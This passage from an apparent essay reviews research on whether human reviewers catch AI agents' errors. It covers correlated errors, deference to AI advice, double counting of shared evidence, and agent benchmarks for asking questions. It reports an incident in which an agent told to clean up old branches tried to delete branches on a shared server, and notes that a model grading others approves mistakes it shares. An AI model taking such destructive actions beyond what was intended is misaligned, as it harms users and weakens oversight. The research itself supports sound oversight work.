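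The comparison of first and final answers also lacks a control group of doctors who took a second look without seeing the AI's answer. Some doctors might have changed their minds anyway. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the endoscopists switched much more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. They abandoned 36% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, but corrected 77% of their wrong ones.

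### Cases on which the AI is unsure

When an agent asks only about flagged cases, the value of asking depends on how well people do on those cases, which most of the studies above don't report separately. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave questions from existing tests to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered science, factual research, reading long texts, logic puzzles and spotting deception.

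On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority of the people who answered each question was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The catch rate, the share of the model's errors on which the majority was right, was therefore about 29%, and the correlation between their errors (phi) was about 0.29. If the errors had been independent, the catch rate would have been about 50%.

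Xu and colleagues made a smaller set from the questions in each source on which the model was least confident. On the 122 of these that they kept for testing, the model's accuracy was 37.7% and the people's was 28.4%, so handing even these questions to people would have reduced the number of right answers.

This set had a larger share of logic puzzles, which people found especially hard, but that accounts for only about four points of the fall in human accuracy. The rest of the fall suggests that many of the same questions were hard for both people and the model.

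Using confidence to choose between the model's answer and the people's answer raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Always choosing the correct answer when either was right would have raised it to 77.8%. Most of that gain was unreachable because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

These people were not specialists, and some questions were at the level of a science doctorate. A developer should do much better on questions about company systems they know. But experts may still miss many of a strong AI's errors, as a small study of rare bone and joint diseases illustrates.

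In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of physicians diagnosed 40 cases, and the model got 36 right. Before getting its help, the senior group had a correct majority on 23 cases and the less experienced group had one on 16. Neither group had a correct majority on any of the four cases the model missed.

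For the senior group, phi is only about 0.39 even though the observed catch rate is zero, because that is the highest value possible when one party is wrong on 4 cases out of 40 and the other on 17. The model made only four errors, so we can't estimate the catch rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as 60%. Individual physicians may also have been right in cases where most of their group was wrong. The study does show that catch rates become harder to measure as AI systems improve. If a model is wrong on one case in ten, researchers need 1,000 cases to observe 100 errors.

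### Forecasts and the outcome they share

For numerical estimates, researchers usually measure the correlation between the sizes of human and AI errors. Byun and Wilder did this for two sets of predictions. In the first, people made 7,383 forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and GPT-5 answered the same questions. The correlation was 0.96. In the second, people and GPT-5-mini predicted the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments, and the correlation was 0.22.

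The correlation of 0.96 between GPT-5's errors and the human forecasters' errors comes partly from the chance outcome that both errors contain, as in Spiro's comparison of AI forecasters, so it doesn't show that they made almost exactly the same mistakes. Even two people who know nothing and always say 50% would have an error correlation of 1.

We can separate the two parts of a forecaster's error:

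error = (forecast − true chance of the event) + (true chance of the event − outcome)

Only the first part depends on the forecaster. The second part is the same for everyone and is often much larger. Suppose the second part has a variance of 0.15, and two forecasters each add an independent error with a variance of 0.01. The correlation between their total errors is then 0.15 ÷ 0.16, or about 0.94, although they have no mistakes in common.

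Averaging their forecasts would reduce the average squared error only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.155. The high correlation therefore correctly indicates that a second forecast can't remove much of the total error. But 0.15 of the original 0.16 is unavoidable, and averaging removes half of the remaining 0.01.

Byun and Wilder's theoretical guarantee depends on the covariance between the two sets of forecasts once the truth is fixed, not on the correlation between their errors. If two people always say 50%, their forecasts don't vary, so this covariance is zero even though the correlation between their errors is 1. A high error correlation of the kind they report for ForecastBench therefore doesn't establish that a cautious combination rule must fail.

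In the ForecastBench data, the human experts' forecasts had an oddly high average squared error of 0.514, and GPT-5's was 0.451. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the experts apparently did about twice as badly as that. Byun and Wilder do not explain why. When they recalibrated the human forecasts, the error fell to 0.154, so the forecasts did contain useful information.

The figure is more puzzling because GPT-5's error fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when Byun and Wilder told it to give an unreasonable prediction in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Both results would make sense if the data recorded many outcomes backwards or matched forecasts with the wrong outcomes, though this is only a guess. Such a mistake would also raise the error correlation, because both errors would be calculated from the same wrong outcome. Until somebody explains the 0.514, the 0.96 is weak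 evidence about how similarly people and GPT-5 forecast.

The survey experiment data show no such anomaly, although the shared outcome may inflate the 0.22 as well. Two people who always predicted the average effect would also make identical errors.

### Prompting an AI to make different errors

Byun and Wilder tried to reduce the correlations by changing the models' prompts. In some prompts, they asked the model to estimate how people would be wrong and adjust its forecast accordingly. In others, they asked it to reason differently from a human forecaster or from its own first attempt, or to ignore background information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation. On ForecastBench, asking the model to correct for human errors raised the correlation from 0.96 to nearly 1.

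The exception was the request for an unreasonable prediction, which changed the correlation on the survey experiments from 0.22 to −0.34. The request also raised the average squared error of the AI's predictions from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining them with the human predictions gave a slightly lower error than before, 0.0049 instead of 0.0051. The recalibrated human predictions alone had an error of 0.0052.

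This is a real example of how a less accurate source can be more useful because its errors are different. The AI's predictions had nearly seven times the error of the recalibrated human predictions, but including them still reduced the combined error by about 6%. This small benefit required a rule that gave the AI's predictions very little weight. An agent that adopted the contrarian predictions on their own would have done much worse.

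Byun and Wilder also tested whether the best weights for combining human and AI predictions carry over from one topic to another. They learned the weights from all topics but one and applied them to the topic they had left out. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the error was about six times as large as when they learned the weights from that topic. For experiments on how the framing of an issue affects opinion, the error was almost the same either way. On ForecastBench, weights from other topics sometimes worked better, perhaps because there were more data to learn from.

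An agent faces the same difficulty when it uses a developer's past answers to decide how much weight to give the next one. A good record on database questions may be a poor guide to how often the developer and the agent are wrong on the same security questions.

### Asking another model instead of a person

An agent could save people's time by asking another AI model, but in the image study, two networks had much more similar scores than a person and a network did. Zöller and colleagues likewise found that language models agreed on their first diagnosis more often with each other than with physicians. The difference was especially large when both parties were wrong.

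In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did a much larger study of how often models make the same mistake. They used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

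When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on Helm, where choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although the two models had no publicly known connection.

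These figures are not directly comparable with phi, because they describe only cases where both models are wrong and don't measure how often that happens. Some wrong options may also tempt people as well as models. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people on these questions, so we can't tell how much of the agreement is specific to AI.

The figures do show that an agent that asks another model for approval could have a mistake approved because the second model would have made it too. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The effect was particularly strong for some models from the same company as the grading model.

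They also asked 20 models to rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own on 450 pairs. The models' deviations from the human ratings typically correlated with each other at about 0.65. But the shared-outcome problem arises here too, because if a human rating was too harsh, every model would appear too generous on that pair, even if all the models were right.

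An agent may do better to ask a second model than a person, even if the model's errors are more similar to its own, because the model may be more accurate. Suppose the agent and the second model are each wrong on 10% of cases, with a phi of 0.5 between their errors. The person is wrong on 25% of cases and has a phi of 0.3 with the agent, similar to the values for the physicians in the vignette study and the people in the mixed test. By the formula for the catch rate, the second model catches 45% of the agent's errors and the person catches 36%. The person would catch more than the model only if their phi with the agent were below about 0.23.

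The other model also has a lower false override rate, at 5% compared with 21%. An agent may therefore gain more from asking a second model when the model and the person can both answer from the same public knowledge, even though the two models share errors. The person is the better choice when the answer depends on something no model has seen, such as what a team agreed in conversation about a folder. Two models without this information may well make the same guess, and their agreement would be no evidence of whether the folder is safe to delete.

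## Experiments in which people see the AI's answer

In some experiments, people who see an AI's answer accept mistakes that they would probably have caught on their own. In others, they keep wrong answers that the AI would have corrected. People may also consider the AI's answer fairly but count evidence twice, because they don't realise that the answer is based on things they already know.

### Cancers that a computer aid missed

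Readers of mammograms miss more cancers when a computer aid fails. Strigini and colleagues could not tell whether this happens because readers depend on the aid's marks or because the same cancers are hard for both the reader and the aid to detect. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) got closer to an answer in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, where one group of readers examined 60 cases with the marks and another group examined the same cases without them.

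Thirty of the patients had cancer. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases on which the aid did badly, so it missed 20 of the 30 cancers. In 11 of those cases it marked only harmless areas, and in nine it marked nothing. Twenty readers saw the marks and 19 others did not. The table shows how often they decided to recall a patient with cancer for further tests.

| What the aid did | Cancers | Recalled by readers without marks | Recalled by readers with marks |
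|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

On the 20 cancers that the aid missed, the catch rate was about 57% for readers without marks and 39% for readers with them.

Both sources of shared error probably contributed. Readers who never saw the aid's marks still did much worse on the cancers it missed than on those it found (57% against 90%), so many of the same cancers were hard for both the readers and the aid. Readers who saw the marks missed a further 18% of the cancers that the aid missed.

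The marks may not explain all of that difference. Alberdi and colleagues added the group without marks only after the other group had done surprisingly badly, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with marks also recalled fewer of the cancers that the aid had marked correctly, although that difference was not statistically significant, and slightly fewer healthy patients. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, but that would not easily explain why the gap between the groups was 25 percentage points for cancers with no marks and only 9 for correctly marked ones.

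Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. Alberdi and colleagues concluded from the readers' comments that six of the cancers were probably undetectable. Without those six, the catch rates are about 62% and 47%.

The readers had some reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring, because all 20 had used the aid in an earlier trial where it missed only about 30% of cancers. Alberdi and colleagues did not tell them that it missed two thirds of the cancers in the new set. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion as before. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the aid had not marked it.

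The influence of bad advice is clearer in a much easier task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and an AI gave wrong advice on images with one particular proportion. People who started with the AI's help made more errors on those images than people who started without it. Hardly anyone misclassified the other images, so the task's difficulty does not explain the errors.

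People who know that an AI makes mistakes can still miss some of them. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 82% of the participants who were not warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. Participants who accepted more of the wrong advice tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

### Grades from a colleague or an AI

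People might also defer to any earlier answer, whoever gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether it matters that the answer comes from an AI. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct. In one version four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the other only one was, so the fair mark was 2. Goulas and colleagues told each teacher, at random, either that the 5 came from a colleague or that it came from an AI.

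| Mark the teacher saw | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's grade | Average distance from the fair mark, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5, when 8 was fair | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, when 2 was fair | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The difference, adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, was 0.30 marks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance when the mark was attributed to a colleague. When the mark was too high, the difference could have been due to chance, so the teachers did not simply trust the AI more.

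Much of the error remained under either label. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 marks away from the fair one, so the averages are equivalent to teachers correcting about half the error when the mark was unfairly low and a little over a third when it was unfairly high, even though the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. Anchoring may explain some of the remaining error, but some teachers may have thought that one correct part out of five deserved more than 2. Goulas and colleagues had no group that graded the exercise without seeing a mark, so we can't separate these explanations.

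They suggest that teachers left harsh AI marks unchanged because harshness made the AI seem competent. In their analysis, teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect of the AI label. But they asked for these views after the teachers had graded the exercise. They also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

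The teachers reviewed only wrong marks, so the experiment shows how well they caught errors but not how often they would overrule correct marks. A teacher who distrusted every mark would have done well.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing the AI's answer draws people towards it, asking for their own answer first should weaken the effect. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's estimates together with each X-ray. The others recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the estimates and could change their diagnosis.

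The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed a diagnosis after learning that the AI disagreed. They were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful. Answering first took no longer overall.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its estimates from the start did only slightly better than the others because they also accepted more of its mistakes. The effect was very small for findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because the radiologists checked those more carefully whatever the AI suggested.

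This was a small study of difficult cases. Fogliato and colleagues chose X-rays on which other radiologists had disagreed and took their majority view as the right answer. They also describe earlier experiments with non-experts, which had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered before seeing it. Green and Chen found that answering first made predictions slightly more accurate, but another experiment by Fogliato and colleagues found no difference.

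Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made a similar comparison with language models. They recruited people online to answer multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They randomly assigned some people to attempt each question alone before opening the chat and others to go straight to the AI.

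When the models answered by themselves, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. People who went straight to the AI were 9 points more accurate with GPT-4o than with Llama, and the gap was only 5 points for people who answered first. We would expect this pattern if answering first makes people harder to influence, since they would then gain less from a strong model and lose less from a weak one. The evidence is weak, though, because the two gaps differ by only four points.

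Answering first therefore seems to protect people from the AI's mistakes but also to make them miss some useful corrections. In the terms used for agents, it should raise both the catch rate and the false override rate.

Most of the difference between the models disappeared even for people who went straight to the AI. Chang and colleagues found two reasons. People often described a question less completely than a test does, which made it harder for the chatbot to answer. They also sometimes noticed mistakes in the AI's reasoning, and Llama made more of them. So the models' own accuracy was a poor guide to how well people did with them, with a correlation of only about 0.45 across questions.

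### How radiologists weigh an AI's probabilities

A person can accept an AI's answer, reject it, or move part of the way towards it. If they move part of the way, the result depends on how well they weigh the AI's answer against what they already know.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various chest conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or further tests. They always saw the X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw probabilities from an AI trained on about 220,000 X-rays. The AI never had the clinical history.

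Most of the radiologists judged each patient only once but worked under all four combinations of information, in random order. Another 33 judged every patient under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 judged each patient without the AI and then again with it. These repeated readings let Agarwal and colleagues measure how much a radiologist's view of the same patient changed. They took the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

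The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's on average, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

This average combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's probabilities helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them do worse when the AI was unsure. It also helped when the radiologists themselves had been unsure, but made them do worse when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Good's theorem on free information implies that someone who weighs evidence correctly will not do worse, on average, for having more of it, so the radiologists must have weighed it badly in some cases.

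Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. Leaving out a constant, the best one was:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.87 × log odds from the radiologist's own reading + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

Ideally, both weights would be 1, and the AI's evidence would include only what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the fitted model, the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of full weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

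Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a person's decisions worse, because the person still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. But someone who overlooks that they share evidence with the AI may move in the wrong direction.

Consider the earlier folder example in which the noise in the agent's and the developer's evidence has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the developer still thinks the folder is 90% likely to be unused, but the agent puts the chance at only 60%. If the developer treats this as independent support, their estimate rises to 93%. But the agent has much of the same evidence, so if the folder were as clearly unused as the developer believes, we would expect the agent to be more confident than 60%. The correct estimate is 85%, so the agent's answer should have made the developer less confident.

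Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' judgements by what would happen if a person ignored the shared evidence but otherwise reasoned correctly. They then measured how seeing the AI's probabilities actually changed the radiologists' average error. The error is the distance between the reported probability and the right answer, which counts as 0 or 1.

| Effect of ignoring shared evidence | Share of judgements | Change in average error |
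|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25% | −0.111 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 54% | +0.033 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22% | +0.043 |

Weighted by how common they are, these changes almost exactly cancel out, which fits the finding that the AI made no difference on average.

The five specialists' opinion is an imperfect standard because they may share a mistake that is common among radiologists, and that mistake would then count as correct. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister their method for choosing between the models, which is a reason for some caution about the weights of 0.87 and 0.26.

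They conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen the AI's answer, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better. This suggests that an agent that needs a person's judgement should hand over the decision without proposing an answer.

### A model of overlapping evidence

Amin and colleagues use a simple model to work out when double counting does enough damage to cancel the benefit of seeing an AI's answer. Evidence comes in separate pieces, each of which is a noisy measurement of the same quantity. The person has some of the pieces and the AI has some, and each of them averages what they have. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has:

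overlap = pieces that both have ÷ pieces that the AI has

The AI's estimate then has two parts:

AI's estimate = overlap × person's estimate + (1 − overlap) × new information

A person who knows the overlap can subtract the first part and respond only to the new information. This can never make them less accurate on average. A person who double counts treats all the AI's pieces as new and weights the two estimates by how many pieces each rests on. If N is the person's number of pieces plus the AI's, and nothing else is known about the quantity, the double counter's error variance is:

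variance of one piece × (N + 2 × number of shared pieces) ÷ N²

Suppose the developer in the budget example remembers 100 past database moves instead of 16, so the developer's typical error is $500. An agent has bills for some number of moves, and 90% of the bills are for moves the developer remembers.

| Agent's bills | Agent's typical error alone | Developer who double counts | Developer who allows for the overlap |
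|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,581 | $514 | $500 |
| 20 | $1,118 | $520 | $499 |
| 80 | $559 | $500 | $494 |
| 100 | $500 | $487 | $487 |
| 110 | $477 | $481 | $477 |

The agent with 20 bills is much more accurate than the agent with 10, but it makes the double-counting developer slightly less accurate. The ten extra bills bring one new move and nine that the developer now counts twice. The developer also gives a stronger AI more weight, knowing that its estimate rests on more bills, and at this stage most of that weight goes to information the developer already had.

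When the agent has fewer than 80 bills, a double-counting developer does best without seeing its estimate. Between 80 and about 107 bills, a developer who sees the estimate is more accurate than either the developer or the agent alone. Above that, the agent does best alone, because the developer's double counting adds more error than their knowledge removes. Amin and colleagues call these three ranges impairment, complementarity and automation.

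The size of each region depends on the overlap. If the person already knows no more than half of the AI's evidence, seeing the AI's estimate helps even a person who double counts, however weak the AI is. If the overlap is above one half, the estimate helps only when the AI has at least (2 × overlap − 1) times as much evidence as the person. More overlap also lowers the point at which the AI does better alone, so the region where the two should work together shrinks from both ends.

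A developer who allows for the overlap would never do worse than the agent, or worse than they would do alone. In this model, then, keeping the two apart is strictly better only when the developer makes the mistake in combining the evidence. Overlap still reduces the possible gain. With 10 bills, even a developer who weighs everything correctly improves by less than a dollar.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the subject and much less on how capable the AI is. If a better model draws more evidence at random from the same pool, a given person will already know about the same share of it. The argument would fail if the better model had a different kind of source, such as a company's private records.

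### Adding trust to the model

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend this model to yes-or-no questions. They also allow for people who know how capable the AI is but still discount its evidence. A person who ignores the overlap completely decides by the sign of:

own log odds + trust × AI's log odds

Trust is 1 if the person gives the AI full weight and lower if they discount it. A weak AI can make such a person less accurate only when:

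overlap > 1 − trust ÷ 2

At full trust, this happens once more than half of the AI's evidence is familiar. At a trust of 0.5, it happens once more than three quarters is familiar. Discounting the AI therefore protects people who double count, and raising their trust to the supposedly correct level could make their judgments worse.

A person with low trust gains less from a capable AI. If half of the AI's evidence is familiar to the person, the AI alone does better than a person with full trust who sees its answer once it has 1.62 times as much evidence as that person. For a person with a trust of 0.5, the threshold is 1.41 times.

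Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from the ChatBench data, using 2,199 answers from 315 of its 643 participants. These 315 people had answered first and then received a definite recommendation from the AI. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy of people with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
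| Estimated overlap | 0.07 | 0.13 |

People with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama did about as well as Llama alone. The 0.8-point difference for Llama could easily be due to chance. Estimated trust was 0.285, meaning people gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the ideal weight.

At that level of trust, even a person who ignored the overlap completely would be worse off seeing a weak AI's answer only if they already had more than about 86% of its evidence. The estimated overlap was far lower, at about 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and close to zero for moral reasoning, so double counting can't have done much harm here. Kong and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that people ignored the overlap entirely, although they could not tell how far people allowed for it.

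The figure of 0.285 may exaggerate how much people distrusted the AI. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues calculated the ideal weight from the AI's reliability on each question, which they measured by having it answer up to 50 times. The participants saw only a single conversation, so they could not have known when the AI deserved the most weight, and some of their apparent distrust may have been a lack of information. This criticism applies less to the estimate of 0.26 for the radiologists, who saw the AI's probabilities.

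Kong and colleagues also simulated settling each disagreement with a statistical rule that used the person's stated confidence and the AI's measured reliability on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people, unlike the rule, could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. A developer who can inspect an agent's reasons may similarly do better than we would expect from their general level of trust in the agent.

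### Relying on the AI too much and too little

Readers of mammograms apparently relied too much on a computer aid, while people using GPT-4o relied on it too little. These findings are compatible because over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong suggestion, is a different mistake from under-reliance, which means rejecting a right one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) count the two separately in their study of how tutors and non-tutors use AI suggestions to assess praise given to students. The same person can make both mistakes, and the radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities gave the AI too little weight overall but still became less accurate in many cases.

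Deference lowers the catch rate only when the agent's answer is wrong, and it is an improvement when the answer is right because it lowers the false override rate. In the earlier example, the agent and the independent developer each get 80 of 100 questions right. Without seeing the agent's answers, the developer corrects 16 of its errors and wrongly rejects 16 of its correct answers. Now the developer sees each proposal first and drops some of these objections, and the agent follows whatever the developer decides.

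| Objections that the developer drops | Catch rate | False override rate | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80 |
| Half of the good ones and half of the bad ones | 40% | 10% | 80 |
| A quarter of the good ones and three quarters of the bad ones | 60% | 5% | 88 |
| Three quarters of the good ones and a quarter of the bad ones | 20% | 15% | 72 |

If the developer drops half of all objections, the catch rate halves but the number of right answers stays the same. A developer who can tell good objections from bad ones gets 88 answers right, even while catching fewer errors than one who never saw the proposals. This is roughly what happened in most of the seven clinical studies.

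Indiscriminate deference does more harm when the agent asks only about flagged cases, because more of its proposals are wrong. In the earlier comparison, the agent gets 40 of the 100 flagged cases wrong. The independent developer with 90% accuracy reduces the number of errors by 30 without seeing the proposals. If the developer sees the proposals and drops half of their objections, correct and incorrect alike, the reduction falls to 15.

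People may not reduce their deference enough for such cases. Kong and colleagues found that participants treated advice from GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama in nearly the same way. The mammogram readers were apparently still reassured by unmarked images when the aid was missing two thirds of the cancers. Likewise, a developer who has learned from experience that an agent is right 95% of the time may trust its proposals just as much on flagged cases, where it is right only 60% of the time.

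## What tests and use of AI agents show about the people they ask

The radiologists, teachers and chatbot users in those experiments answered the same question as the AI, mostly from the same evidence. An agent can also ask about something that only the person knows, and then the two have much less reason to make the same mistake.

### Private facts and judgements

Some of an agent's questions are about private facts, such as a preference, a budget or a rule that nobody wrote down. The person may misremember these, but that error has little to do with whatever misled the agent. Other questions call for a judgement, such as whether a change is safe, and a developer may base that judgement on the same files the agent used.

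The same task can often lead to either kind of question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by their names and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

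If the agent had asked, "May I delete the branches on this list?", the user might have seen only old names and said yes. If it had asked, "Do you mean the branches on your computer or the ones on the server?", the answer would have exposed the misunderstanding, and only the user could have given it.

The agent with the storage folder has a similar choice. If it asks "Is this folder safe to delete?", the developer will check the outdated inventory. It could instead ask whether anybody has written a program in the past eight months that uses billing data, which the inventory can't show. But the developer may not know, and an agent that trusts the inventory has no reason to ask.

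Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how common each kind of question is. The company used its Claude model to classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, had stopped work in a sample of 500,000 turns. The agent asked for information or access (test results, a clearer request, or a missing password or token) in 46% of cases, and for approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. In another 35% it offered a choice between approaches, which could be either kind of question, since the user may have a preference or may only be guessing which approach will work.

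Users also supply facts without being asked. The most common reason they interrupted the agent (32%) was to give it missing technical context or correct it.

### Tests in which the person knows the answer

Wang and colleagues tested their rules for asking in a case study where four agents, all running GPT-6.1 Sol, each made a purchase for the same manager. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit, but the manager had not stated the limit. The agent could ask the manager or search old documents, with a 24% chance of finding the limit on the first search. The manager was a script that always returned the true limit.

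Every question to a shared manager makes the other agents wait longer. Wang and colleagues' policy accounts for this by estimating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching carried a high penalty, agents using the policy asked 3.0 questions per group of four tasks, compared with 4.0 under a policy of always asking. Their combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions was 11% lower on average, though the difference varied a lot between the ten groups. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy's combined penalty was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible.

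The agents could make all 640 supplier choices correctly because every answer was true and every successful search found the current limit. Wang and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations. If the manager had sometimes given the wrong limit, agents that asked more would have received more wrong limits, and the policies might have ranked differently.

The assumption matters most for a manager who has to look the answer up. Suppose the manager searches the same documents as the agent and, like the agent, has an 80% chance of finding the limit if it is there. In Wang and colleagues' case study it is there 30% of the time, so the manager has a 24% chance of finding it before the agent searches, but only about a 6% chance after the agent has searched and failed. If the agent asks only after a failed search, it therefore asks this manager in the cases where the manager is least able to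 help, though a manager who already knows the limit is as useful as before.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) set harder problems in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing and staffing. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, either a person or a simulation, has notes with facts missing from both. Some of these facts show that the records are wrong. In one task, the records still list a worker for routine nursing checks although their certificate has lapsed.

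Tang and colleagues used optimisation software to work out which facts matter. One task involves planning rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. That deadline sounds just as important, but it doesn't change the best plan.

How much a fact matters can also depend on what else the agent knows. Learning of a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes makes no difference to an agent that has only the records. But if an agent knows every fact except this one, even its safest plan could cost 14% more than the best one.

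The next table shows how four models did with a simulated operator. An unworkable plan is one that nobody could carry out under the true conditions. The agent could revise its plan up to twice if the operator rejected it.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
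| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures happened because the agent did not obtain information that the operator had. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the plan and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that would not, so their questions only slightly favored the facts that mattered. On the 17 larger tasks whose best plans were known, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

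An operator whose errors are independent of the agent's can't help if the agent doesn't ask the right question. But the benchmark probably makes finding that question look harder than it often is in real work. Its operators answer only questions about a specific object, because otherwise an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and get every note at once. A real dispatcher asked that question might well mention a driver who has to be back by ten.

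### What truthful answers leave out

The simulated operator in Ask2Decide gave wrong or invented answers only 1.1% of the time. Tang and colleagues based it on 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. Those people had little opportunity to be wrong because they had the notes in front of them, an optional tool that pointed to the relevant note, and software that checked every plan against the true conditions. Tang and colleagues provided this help so that the participants could answer as readily as experts in each field.

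We therefore can't use the benchmark to estimate how often operators and agents make the same mistakes. A nursing supervisor who relied on the outdated records would have told the agent that the worker was qualified, and would have approved the plan. The improvement between first and final plans also depends on an operator who knows when a plan is wrong. Without the automatic check, some unworkable plans would have got through.

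The sessions do show that people can be right and still not say what the agent needs. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, while a basic simulated operator left that fact out only 7% of the time. A correct "no" gives the agent the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but when there are many possible answers, such as which route each driver should take, the agent learns only that it should try again. Tests with a basic simulated operator will therefore tend to overstate how much each reply helps.

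In Pathak and Krishna's robot model, people can answer wrongly, but they are equally likely to do so whether or not the robot is right, so the model does not test shared errors either.

### How often people approve what agents propose

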